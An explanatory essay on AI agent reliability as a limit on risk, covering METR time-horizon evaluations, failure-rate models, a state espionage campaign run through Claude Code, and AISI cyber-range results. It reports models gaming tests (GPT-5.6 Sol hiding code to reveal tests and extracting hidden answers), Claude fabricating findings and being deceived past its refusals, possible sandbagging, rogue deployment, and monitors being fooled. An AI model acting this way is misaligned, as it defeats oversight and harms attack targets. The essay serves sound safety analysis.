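The model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, attempted 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR had estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then fitted a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 30 minutes. For GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, the two horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 26 minutes.

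Because a developer might use a dangerous model internally before releasing it, METR also projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead. It simulated many combinations of growth rate and current horizon that fitted the data on OpenAI's models. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release, which moved the whole projection forward. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the simulated horizons for each future date, was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most ways of doing the projection would give less than 20 hours, unless OpenAI made a major breakthrough or increased its computing power unusually fast.

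An agent at that level would probably still fail more than half the time on projects that take a programmer over 20 hours, such as writing a text adventure game to a specification. METR also expected the 80% horizon to stay at about a quarter of the 50% horizon unless robustness improved significantly. The 80% horizon would then be roughly 3 hours 20 minutes, so the agent would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert program for a new board game.

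### Why both dangers seemed to need reliable agents

METR estimated that, in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and fully understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. Researchers who checked all of an agent's code therefore could not work ten times as fast, even if the agent wrote it instantly. They would need agents that could work with almost no oversight, and METR did not expect agents to become that reliable within six months. The time spent checking makes an unreliable agent less useful to an employer, and it also limits how fast AI can improve itself.

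In assessing the risk of rogue replication, METR relied on the opposition an agent would face. The agent would have to hide from police and fraud-detection teams. METR expected this to require "significant robustness and reliability" in far more complex operations than those it had tested. It also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its tasks. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when they tried to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party.

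This is a good reason to doubt that one agent could survive on its own, but an agent that can replicate can try again when an attempt fails. Suppose each copy of a rogue agent tries ten times to set up another before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt has a 15% chance of success. It leaves 1.5 new copies on average, so the number of copies grows even though most attempts fail. If people shut each copy down after five attempts, it leaves 0.75 on average and the copies die out. Unreliability then protects people only if they notice the failures and act on them quickly.

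METR also used unreliability to defend the measurements themselves. A model might deliberately do badly in a test to seem harmless. METR looked at 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign that it had considered this. It also argued that the model was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage, since its 80% horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours. Using a model's poor results as evidence that the results are honest could be circular, but METR reduced that risk by basing the horizon estimate largely on earlier models.

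Several checks suggested that the horizon was not a serious underestimate. The agent had cheated in 14 of 385 runs on the longer tasks, and METR had counted those runs as failures. Counting them as successes and removing seven faulty tasks raised the 50% horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, still far below a level that worried METR. The agent also failed all five attempts at each of two trial projects of more than 20 hours.

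METR also scored an imaginary agent that matched, on each task, the best result any real agent had achieved. Its horizon was about 10 hours. METR stressed that nobody could build such an agent if it had only one attempt at each task. But someone who can run several agents and recognise a correct result has more than one attempt, so horizons measured on single attempts may understate what that person can achieve.

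### What the public could not check

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the assessment before publication. METR writes that it understood this review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions in response. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

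The assessment also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. If that last assurance were wrong, the measured horizon could be far too short. METR also cited confidential information from OpenAI in support of its 20-hour limit, so readers can't test this part of the argument.

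Clymer and colleagues recommend stronger oversight. Evaluators would hear a "risk case" against the system as well as the developer's safety case, and auditors could withdraw approval if new evidence undermined the safety case, a power METR did not have over OpenAI.

Similar restrictions applied to later assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it.

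### How the chance of success falls as tasks get longer

METR measured horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%. A hospital or a bank may need 99%, while a criminal may accept 10%. Estimating horizons at these other rates requires a theory of how failure depends on task length.

Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed the simplest one. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the work as a person would do it. If H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, then

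chance of success = 2^(−t/H)

H works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If H is one day's work, an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord pointed out that this pattern would arise if a long task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them ruined the whole task. The pattern would also suggest that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

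Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, k:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he described the models as clustering around 0.6.

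To find the longest task an agent can complete at a success rate q, one turns the formula round:

horizon at success rate q = H × (ln(1/q) / ln 2)^(1/k)

The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The figures are arithmetic from the two models, not measurements.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
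| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 10% | 53 hours | 118 hours |
| 1% | 106 hours | 376 hours |

Ord's correction therefore lowers the estimate of what the agent can do for users who need near-certainty and raises it for users who can accept rare success. The agent completes half of all tasks that take a person two days, but the first group could trust it only with tasks that take a person less than a minute. For the second group, it would complete one in ten tasks that take a person about three working weeks.

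The difference grows if that person can try repeatedly. For a 160-hour task, or four working weeks, the constant model gives a 0.1% chance of success and the falling model gives 6.3%. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2% under the first model and 73% under the second.

### Do agents recover, or are some long tasks just easier?

These calculations assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Whether that is true depends on why k is below 1. Hamilton takes the low values as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. If so, an attacker could hope to complete most long tasks by trying enough times.

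Before Hamilton's analysis, Ord had described another possibility, that some tasks are easier than others of the same length. The agent tends to fail early on the hard ones, so the tasks on which it lasts longer are mostly easy. The average risk of failure then appears to fall over time even if it stays constant within each task. In that case, the rare successes on long tasks would come mostly from the easy ones, and retrying a hard one would help much less.

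METR's results partly support this second explanation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited attempts would therefore raise its success rate on such tasks from about half to only about two-thirds. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because METR usually runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail all six more than half the time.

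People in METR's data had a k of about 0.37, well below the models'. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get started rarely fail later. But the human figures combine people of differing ability, and Ord notes that this mix could produce the same pattern even if nobody recovered from mistakes.

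### How little anyone knows about 99% reliability

Results near the middle of the curve are weak evidence about its ends. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, with each fitting better for seven of the 14 models. Yet Ord reports that the 99% horizon is about 20 times as long under METR's curve as under Hamilton's. He slightly prefers Hamilton's because it seems more plausible in advance, but warns that the data can't show which curve is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

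The result is also sensitive to k. At 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range, the 99% horizon in the table would be about nine minutes instead of 50 seconds. A single model can also depart far from the pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. Because of that gap, Ord expected a low, human-like k, and he was puzzled that the fitted value was similar to other models'.

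METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Anyone who argues that an agent is safe because it can't reach 99% reliability is therefore relying on a figure nobody has measured.

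The evidence on how fast the protection disappears is somewhat clearer. Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and its k, although larger models failed less often overall. If k stays the same, the 99% and 10% horizons double whenever the 50% horizon does. Ord calculated that if the horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With k at 0.6, the delay would be about six years. A plan that needs near-certainty would thus stay out of reach for years after agents could complete it half the time, while a plan that needs only one success in ten would come within reach earlier.

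The METR paper that introduced this measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth of horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If this is right, agents become more capable at long tasks largely by becoming less brittle, so an argument that relies on their brittleness will hold only for a limited time.

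### Did the projection hold?

METR's worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes applied to OpenAI's models in April 2026. The table compares it with METR's later measurements, two of which are for Anthropic models.

| Model | Developer | Published | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
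| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | OpenAI | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | OpenAI | June 2026 | over 270 hours | – |

For OpenAI, the projection seems to have held through the winter. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. That puts GPT-5.2 at about six hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was still below the April ceiling in June by METR's usual method, but its other two values are far above that ceiling.

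Anthropic's models passed the ceiling by May. METR had made no projection for Anthropic, so this does not refute METR. But anyone who had taken the ceiling as a limit on AI agents in general would have been wrong within about six months.

These comparisons are rough. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake. The newest models solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so it is difficult to put an upper limit on what they can do, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

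METR's argument depended more on reliability than on the 50% horizon, and its reasoning about reliability held up better. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, so it would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, as METR had expected of agents in this period. That figure also lies between the earlier table's two predictions for an agent with a 16-hour horizon, although 16 hours was only a lower limit. But when METR argued that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was too unreliable to sabotage a test, it thought that model's 80% horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours. Mythos Preview's was well above that, so METR could not have made the same argument about it.

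According to METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An employer is right to count such runs as failures, because the agent did not do the work. But in a risk assessment, the resulting low score is not evidence of inability, because an agent that breaks into the test has shown a skill that could help it escape control. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement.

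### Faster research without reliable agents

By 2026 developers were citing their models' inability to do certain tasks as evidence of low risk in their own risk reports. In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. In May METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields.

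METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR's own 2025 argument had ruled out only a tenfold acceleration. If checking takes slightly more than a tenth of the time, researchers can still become several times faster.

METR's later work suggests that this has begun. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes an investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very uncertain of this figure. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did little research entirely on its own.

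If these estimates are right, agents sped up AI development before they were reliable enough to work unsupervised. But the public can do little to check the estimates. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had considered most useful, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR also warns that its index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

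Anthropic had also set a threshold as an early warning of danger from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

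Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers evidence that unreliability still limits what agents can do. He argues that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that agents inside OpenAI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Real work is messier than a benchmark, where software can mark each answer right or wrong. His evidence counts against forecasts that agents will soon run whole projects alone. It conflicts less with METR's findings at Anthropic, because an agent that is reliable only on short tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time.

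### From inability to control

METR's conclusions about rogue agents have become more guarded. In early 2026 it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

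The agents' uneven abilities help to explain this. They completed projects that take experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, as when rewriting an existing program. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. An agent rewriting a program can test its work and correct its mistakes, but one trying to stay hidden may learn of a mistake only when it gets caught. Unreliability therefore gave more protection against secret operations than against software projects of similar length.

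This is largely what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, because it assumes that companies look for rogue agents and try to stop them. A METR researcher tested part of that assumption by working inside Anthropic and playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost at once. The most capable models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

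In June METR still thought limited capability did more than good intentions to prevent current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control. It expected intentions to matter more as capability grew. It found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour and would probably have noticed something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

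Such conclusions are becoming harder to keep up to date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR now favours repeated assessments of a whole company over a single assessment when a model comes out. In its early-2026 study, it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. If that is right, any finding of inability will not stay true for long.

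## An espionage campaign slowed by an AI's false claims

A rogue AI agent would have to hide its mistakes from the people searching for it, but an agent working for spies or criminals has people who can correct its mistakes before they expose the operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of spies used Claude, the company's AI model, to break into companies and government agencies, although Claude sometimes reported successes it had not had.

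### What Anthropic reported

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the operation and named the group behind it GTG-1002. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

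The group built software that ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against several targets at once. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to start breaking in, whether to use stolen login details and which data to take. In a shorter post with the same title, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

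Brittleness both helped and hindered the group. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, but the attackers deceived it about the purpose of their requests. The group could not have used Claude in this way without this failure under attack.

The false claims were closer to random failure, since nobody had provoked them. Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

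Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations. But it also found evidence that the group had passed its access to breached organisations on to other teams, so the bans may not have ended the spying there.

### How autonomous was the campaign?

Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. Researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, stress that the attack was not entirely autonomous. Human hackers monitored the agents, reviewed their work for accuracy and redirected them.

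Anthropic's own account includes this supervision, so the disagreement is mainly about how much it mattered. The 80–90% figure can't settle that, because Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of Claude's activity. An agent that sends thousands of requests will account for most of the activity even if a few human decisions determine the outcome. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. If the hackers checked results by hand or used other tools, the AI's true share was smaller.

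Some early claims about the campaign's speed were also wrong. Anthropic's post first reported thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second. CFR's account still describes the agents as carrying out thousands of actions per second.

The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* notes that Anthropic did not explain why it linked the group to Beijing. Anthropic's report also contains no technical traces of the intrusions that other security teams could compare with their own records, so outsiders largely have to trust the company's account of the campaign.

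The Record contrasts the campaign with an earlier 2025 study involving Carnegie Mellon University, which found that almost no popular language model could attack a network of several machines on its own. The models may have improved since then, or GTG-1002's human operators may have done what the models couldn't. If the operators did more of the work than Anthropic thinks, Claude's unreliability limited the campaign more than the headline figure suggests.

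### What the false claims cost the attackers

Most of the 30 targets apparently escaped, but Anthropic doesn't say why, so it's unclear how much the false claims protected them. Some organisations may have had good defences, and Anthropic's intervention may have interrupted other attacks.

Two examples in the report suggest that supervision took little time. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person spent five to 20 minutes. Even if the longest reviews went with the shortest runs, people spent only a sixth as long as Claude did. At that ratio, one person could supervise at least six agents at once. Supervision may have taken longer than this, because the examples may not include all the time people spent checking for false claims.

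Some of the false claims were also easy to expose, because trying login details shows whether they work. But failed logins can alert the target.

Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* remarks that attackers may struggle as much as defenders to decide whether to trust an AI's output. Checking takes similar effort for both, but the consequences of an error can be very different. A spy who discovers that a lead is false can drop it and try another, whereas an airline whose AI agent refunds the wrong amount has already affected a customer.

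Checking Claude's findings also takes skill. GTG-1002 was well funded and professional, so its members could probably recognise false ones. Anthropic warns that less experienced groups may now be able to run attacks on this scale. Such groups would find it harder to tell Claude's real findings from its false ones, so Claude's unreliability would probably protect people better against them than against a state.

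### When unreliability stops an attacker

Defenders who notice failed attempts can stop even an attacker who is free to retry, and a simple formula gives the attacker's remaining chance. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability d, defenders catch the attacker and shut them out for good. Otherwise nothing changes and the attacker can try again. If S is the chance of eventually succeeding, then

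S = p + (1 − p − d) × S

The first term is immediate success. The second is the chance of ending up back at the start, multiplied by the chance of succeeding from there. Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d)

The odds of success are therefore p to d, so doubling an agent's success rate helps the attacker exactly as much as halving the chance of detection. The table shows this with invented numbers.

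| Chance of success per attempt | Defenders catch 10% of attempts | Defenders catch 30% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 50% |
| 5% | 33% | 14% |

An attacker with a fairly capable agent and inattentive defenders (p = 0.3, d = 0.1) eventually succeeds 75% of the time. With a much less reliable agent and more alert defenders (p = 0.05, d = 0.3), the attacker succeeds 14% of the time. If defenders never catch anyone (d = 0), the result is the same as pass@k with unlimited attempts, and even the worse agent eventually succeeds, after 20 attempts on average.

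Human checking raises the attacker's chance of success even if the model doesn't improve. If the attacker's staff reviewed the worse agent's work and stopped half of the blunders that would have exposed the operation, the chance of detection would fall from 30% to 15% per attempt, and the chance of eventual success would rise from 14% to 25%.

The number of breaches also depends on how much of the operation a detection ends. If the attacker in the 14% case targets 30 organisations and each can protect only itself, the attacker will breach about four of them on average. If one detection anywhere ends the whole campaign, and the attacker makes one attempt at a time, the average falls to about 0.17 breaches. An AI company that monitors its own service can sometimes end a whole campaign by banning an account that is attacking many targets. Anthropic did this to GTG-1002, but only after several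 break-ins.

The formula treats p and d as fixed, but both sides can learn from a failed attempt. It also assumes that exclusion is permanent, but a determined group may open new accounts or return by another route.

### Completing an attack without human help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far AI agents can get when nobody checks their work. It tells them to attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network. An attack on it has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

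The table also includes two of AISI's other ranges, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, and the more heavily protected Zero Energy.

| Model | Results published | Range | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | The Last Ones | None (16 steps on average) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
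| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but it was still an unreliable attacker, completing three of its ten runs. Since those three runs account for 96 steps, the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 managed.

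The May results appeared in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With ten runs each, the rise from three completions to six could be chance. Better evidence of progress is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not. (Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported two completions for GPT-5.5, but AISI's later figure is three.)

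In a chain this long, a small gain in reliability at each step greatly improves the chance of finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, an agent that finished 30% of runs would get each step right about 96.3% of the time. To finish 60% of runs, it would need to get each step right about 98.4% of the time.

AISI found even greater reliability on narrower tasks that test individual skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly after it detected GTG-1002, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on these tasks. By May, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI could not tell how quickly the model's reliability would fall on longer tasks.

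The Last Ones was much easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI gave the agents access to the network at the start. The network had no human defenders or defensive software, and AISI did not penalize agents for actions that would normally set off an alarm. In the formula, this set d to zero. The results measured how often an agent could finish an undisturbed attack, and AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

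### A better-defended network, but nobody on guard

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the agent to find. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run. AISI had disabled the safeguards that would normally restrict them.

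Mathur gives the number of runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run short. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, though even that rate would be more than enough for espionage.

These tests don't measure how often models make false claims, so they can't show whether newer models make fewer. But an agent that finishes such an attack alone must either make few serious ones or discover them itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GTG-1002 had needed people to check Claude's results, whereas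 these models did much of their own checking. On this test, at least, the obstacle Anthropic described in 2025 no longer prevented a fully autonomous attack.

Retries have also become cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, an agent that succeeded only one time in ten would cost about $1,700 per success on average, provided nobody noticed the failures.

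Zero Energy did not test whether anyone would notice. It had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to investigate alarms or respond to them. Help Net Security lists several other limits:

- AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.
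- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026.

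Separate tests by Irregular, an AI security company, suggest that skill at attacking has grown faster than skill at hiding. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that the model succeeded in 100% of short network-attack exercises, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but scores on evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

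These scores suggest that p can rise a great deal while d hardly falls, although they don't estimate either one in a real attack. That pattern would make a watchful security team more valuable. If p were 0.9 and defenders caught the remaining 10% of attempts, the attacker would succeed 90% of the time. To bring that down to 50%, defenders would have to catch as many attempts as succeeded, which they could do only by stopping many that would otherwise have worked.

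### Cheap attempts against real organisations

Attackers don't need the most reliable models if their targets are poorly protected. According to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, the NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen significantly since September. The attackers were misusing software that organisations use to test their own defences. Some attacks breached systems or made services unavailable.

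The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited, but attackers could now try more quickly and persistently, at low cost. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the agency's warning that AI tools can now take minutes to find weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. When an organisation monitors its systems poorly, d is close to zero, so even an agent with a low success rate may get in if its operator keeps trying.

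Many of these attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can download, or bought access to other models through illegal resellers. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computers avoids the kind of monitoring that exposed GTG-1002. Then only the target, or others watching the network, can notice the failed attempts.

Haigh's advice to organisations addresses both sides of the formula. Repairing weaknesses within hours and taking unneeded services off the internet give an attacker fewer ways to succeed. Continuous monitoring and a rapid response make it more likely that a failed attempt will be the last. He also recommends preparing to isolate and recover compromised systems, which limits the damage if an attack succeeds.

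## Do capable systems fail at random or in pursuit of the wrong goal?

In the espionage campaign, people supplied the harmful goal and Claude's false claims hindered them. When nobody gives an AI system a harmful goal, the danger depends on how the system fails. A system that fails differently each time may cause accidents but is unlikely to carry out a long harmful plan, while one that fails the same way each time may be skilfully pursuing a goal nobody wanted.

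*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models fail at random or in pursuit of the wrong goal. It built on a 2023 essay by co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He doubted that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal very consistently, as many fears about it assume, because people are intelligent and still behave inconsistently. He proposed that the more intelligent something is, the less well a single goal explains its behaviour.

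To test the idea, he asked some people to rank AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. In every category, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But these were opinions, and people may find it harder to work out what a more intelligent entity is trying to do. The 2026 experiments measured AI models' errors directly.

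### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose three AI systems each have to keep a room at 20°C. System A always sets the heating to 23°C. System B sets it to 17°C half the time and 23°C the other half. System C picks at random between 19.9°C and 20.1°C.

A and B are both three degrees off every time, so each has an average squared error of 9. A's error is all bias, which is the gap between a system's average output and the target. B's average is exactly right, so its error is all variance, the spread of its outputs around their own average. The two parts add up to the total:

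error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

| System | Settings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 23°C | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 17°C or 23°C | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 19.9°C or 20.1°C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

C is as incoherent as B, even though its errors are too small for anyone in the room to notice, because the measure describes the kind of errors a system makes, not their size.

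A and B need different repairs. Averaging nine of B's settings cuts the variance from 9 to 1, but averaging A's settings changes nothing.

Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead generally ran an already trained model at least 30 times on each question. They also had to adapt the formula to tasks without a numerical answer. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure of error was the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

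On this measure, even a model that swings between two options at random is partly biased. Suppose one model gives the correct option a probability of 90% on half its runs and 10% on the other half, while another gives it 30% every time. Both have an average error of 1.20. The second model's error is all bias. Only 42% of the first model's error counts as variance. The rest is bias, because the model's average answer (taken on a logarithmic scale) is an even split between the two options, which is still wrong.

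For programming tasks, the team recorded which automated tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a test with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is p. A model that improves from passing 10% of the time to 90% therefore goes from 10% to 90% incoherence while failing far less often. Pass rate and incoherence are less closely linked when a score combines many tests. But incoherence can still rise because a model succeeds more often, much as some agents in the Princeton study became less consistent once they could do part of their work.

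### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The team ran its experiments in summer 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were then among the leading reasoning models. It also tested Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The team also trained its own small models on an artificial task.

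| What changed | Tasks | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that needed longer reasoning or more actions | All types | Rose |
| Longer attempts at the same question | GPQA, SWE-bench | Rose |
| Setting the model to reason for longer | GPQA | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Larger model, easy questions | MMLU | Fell |
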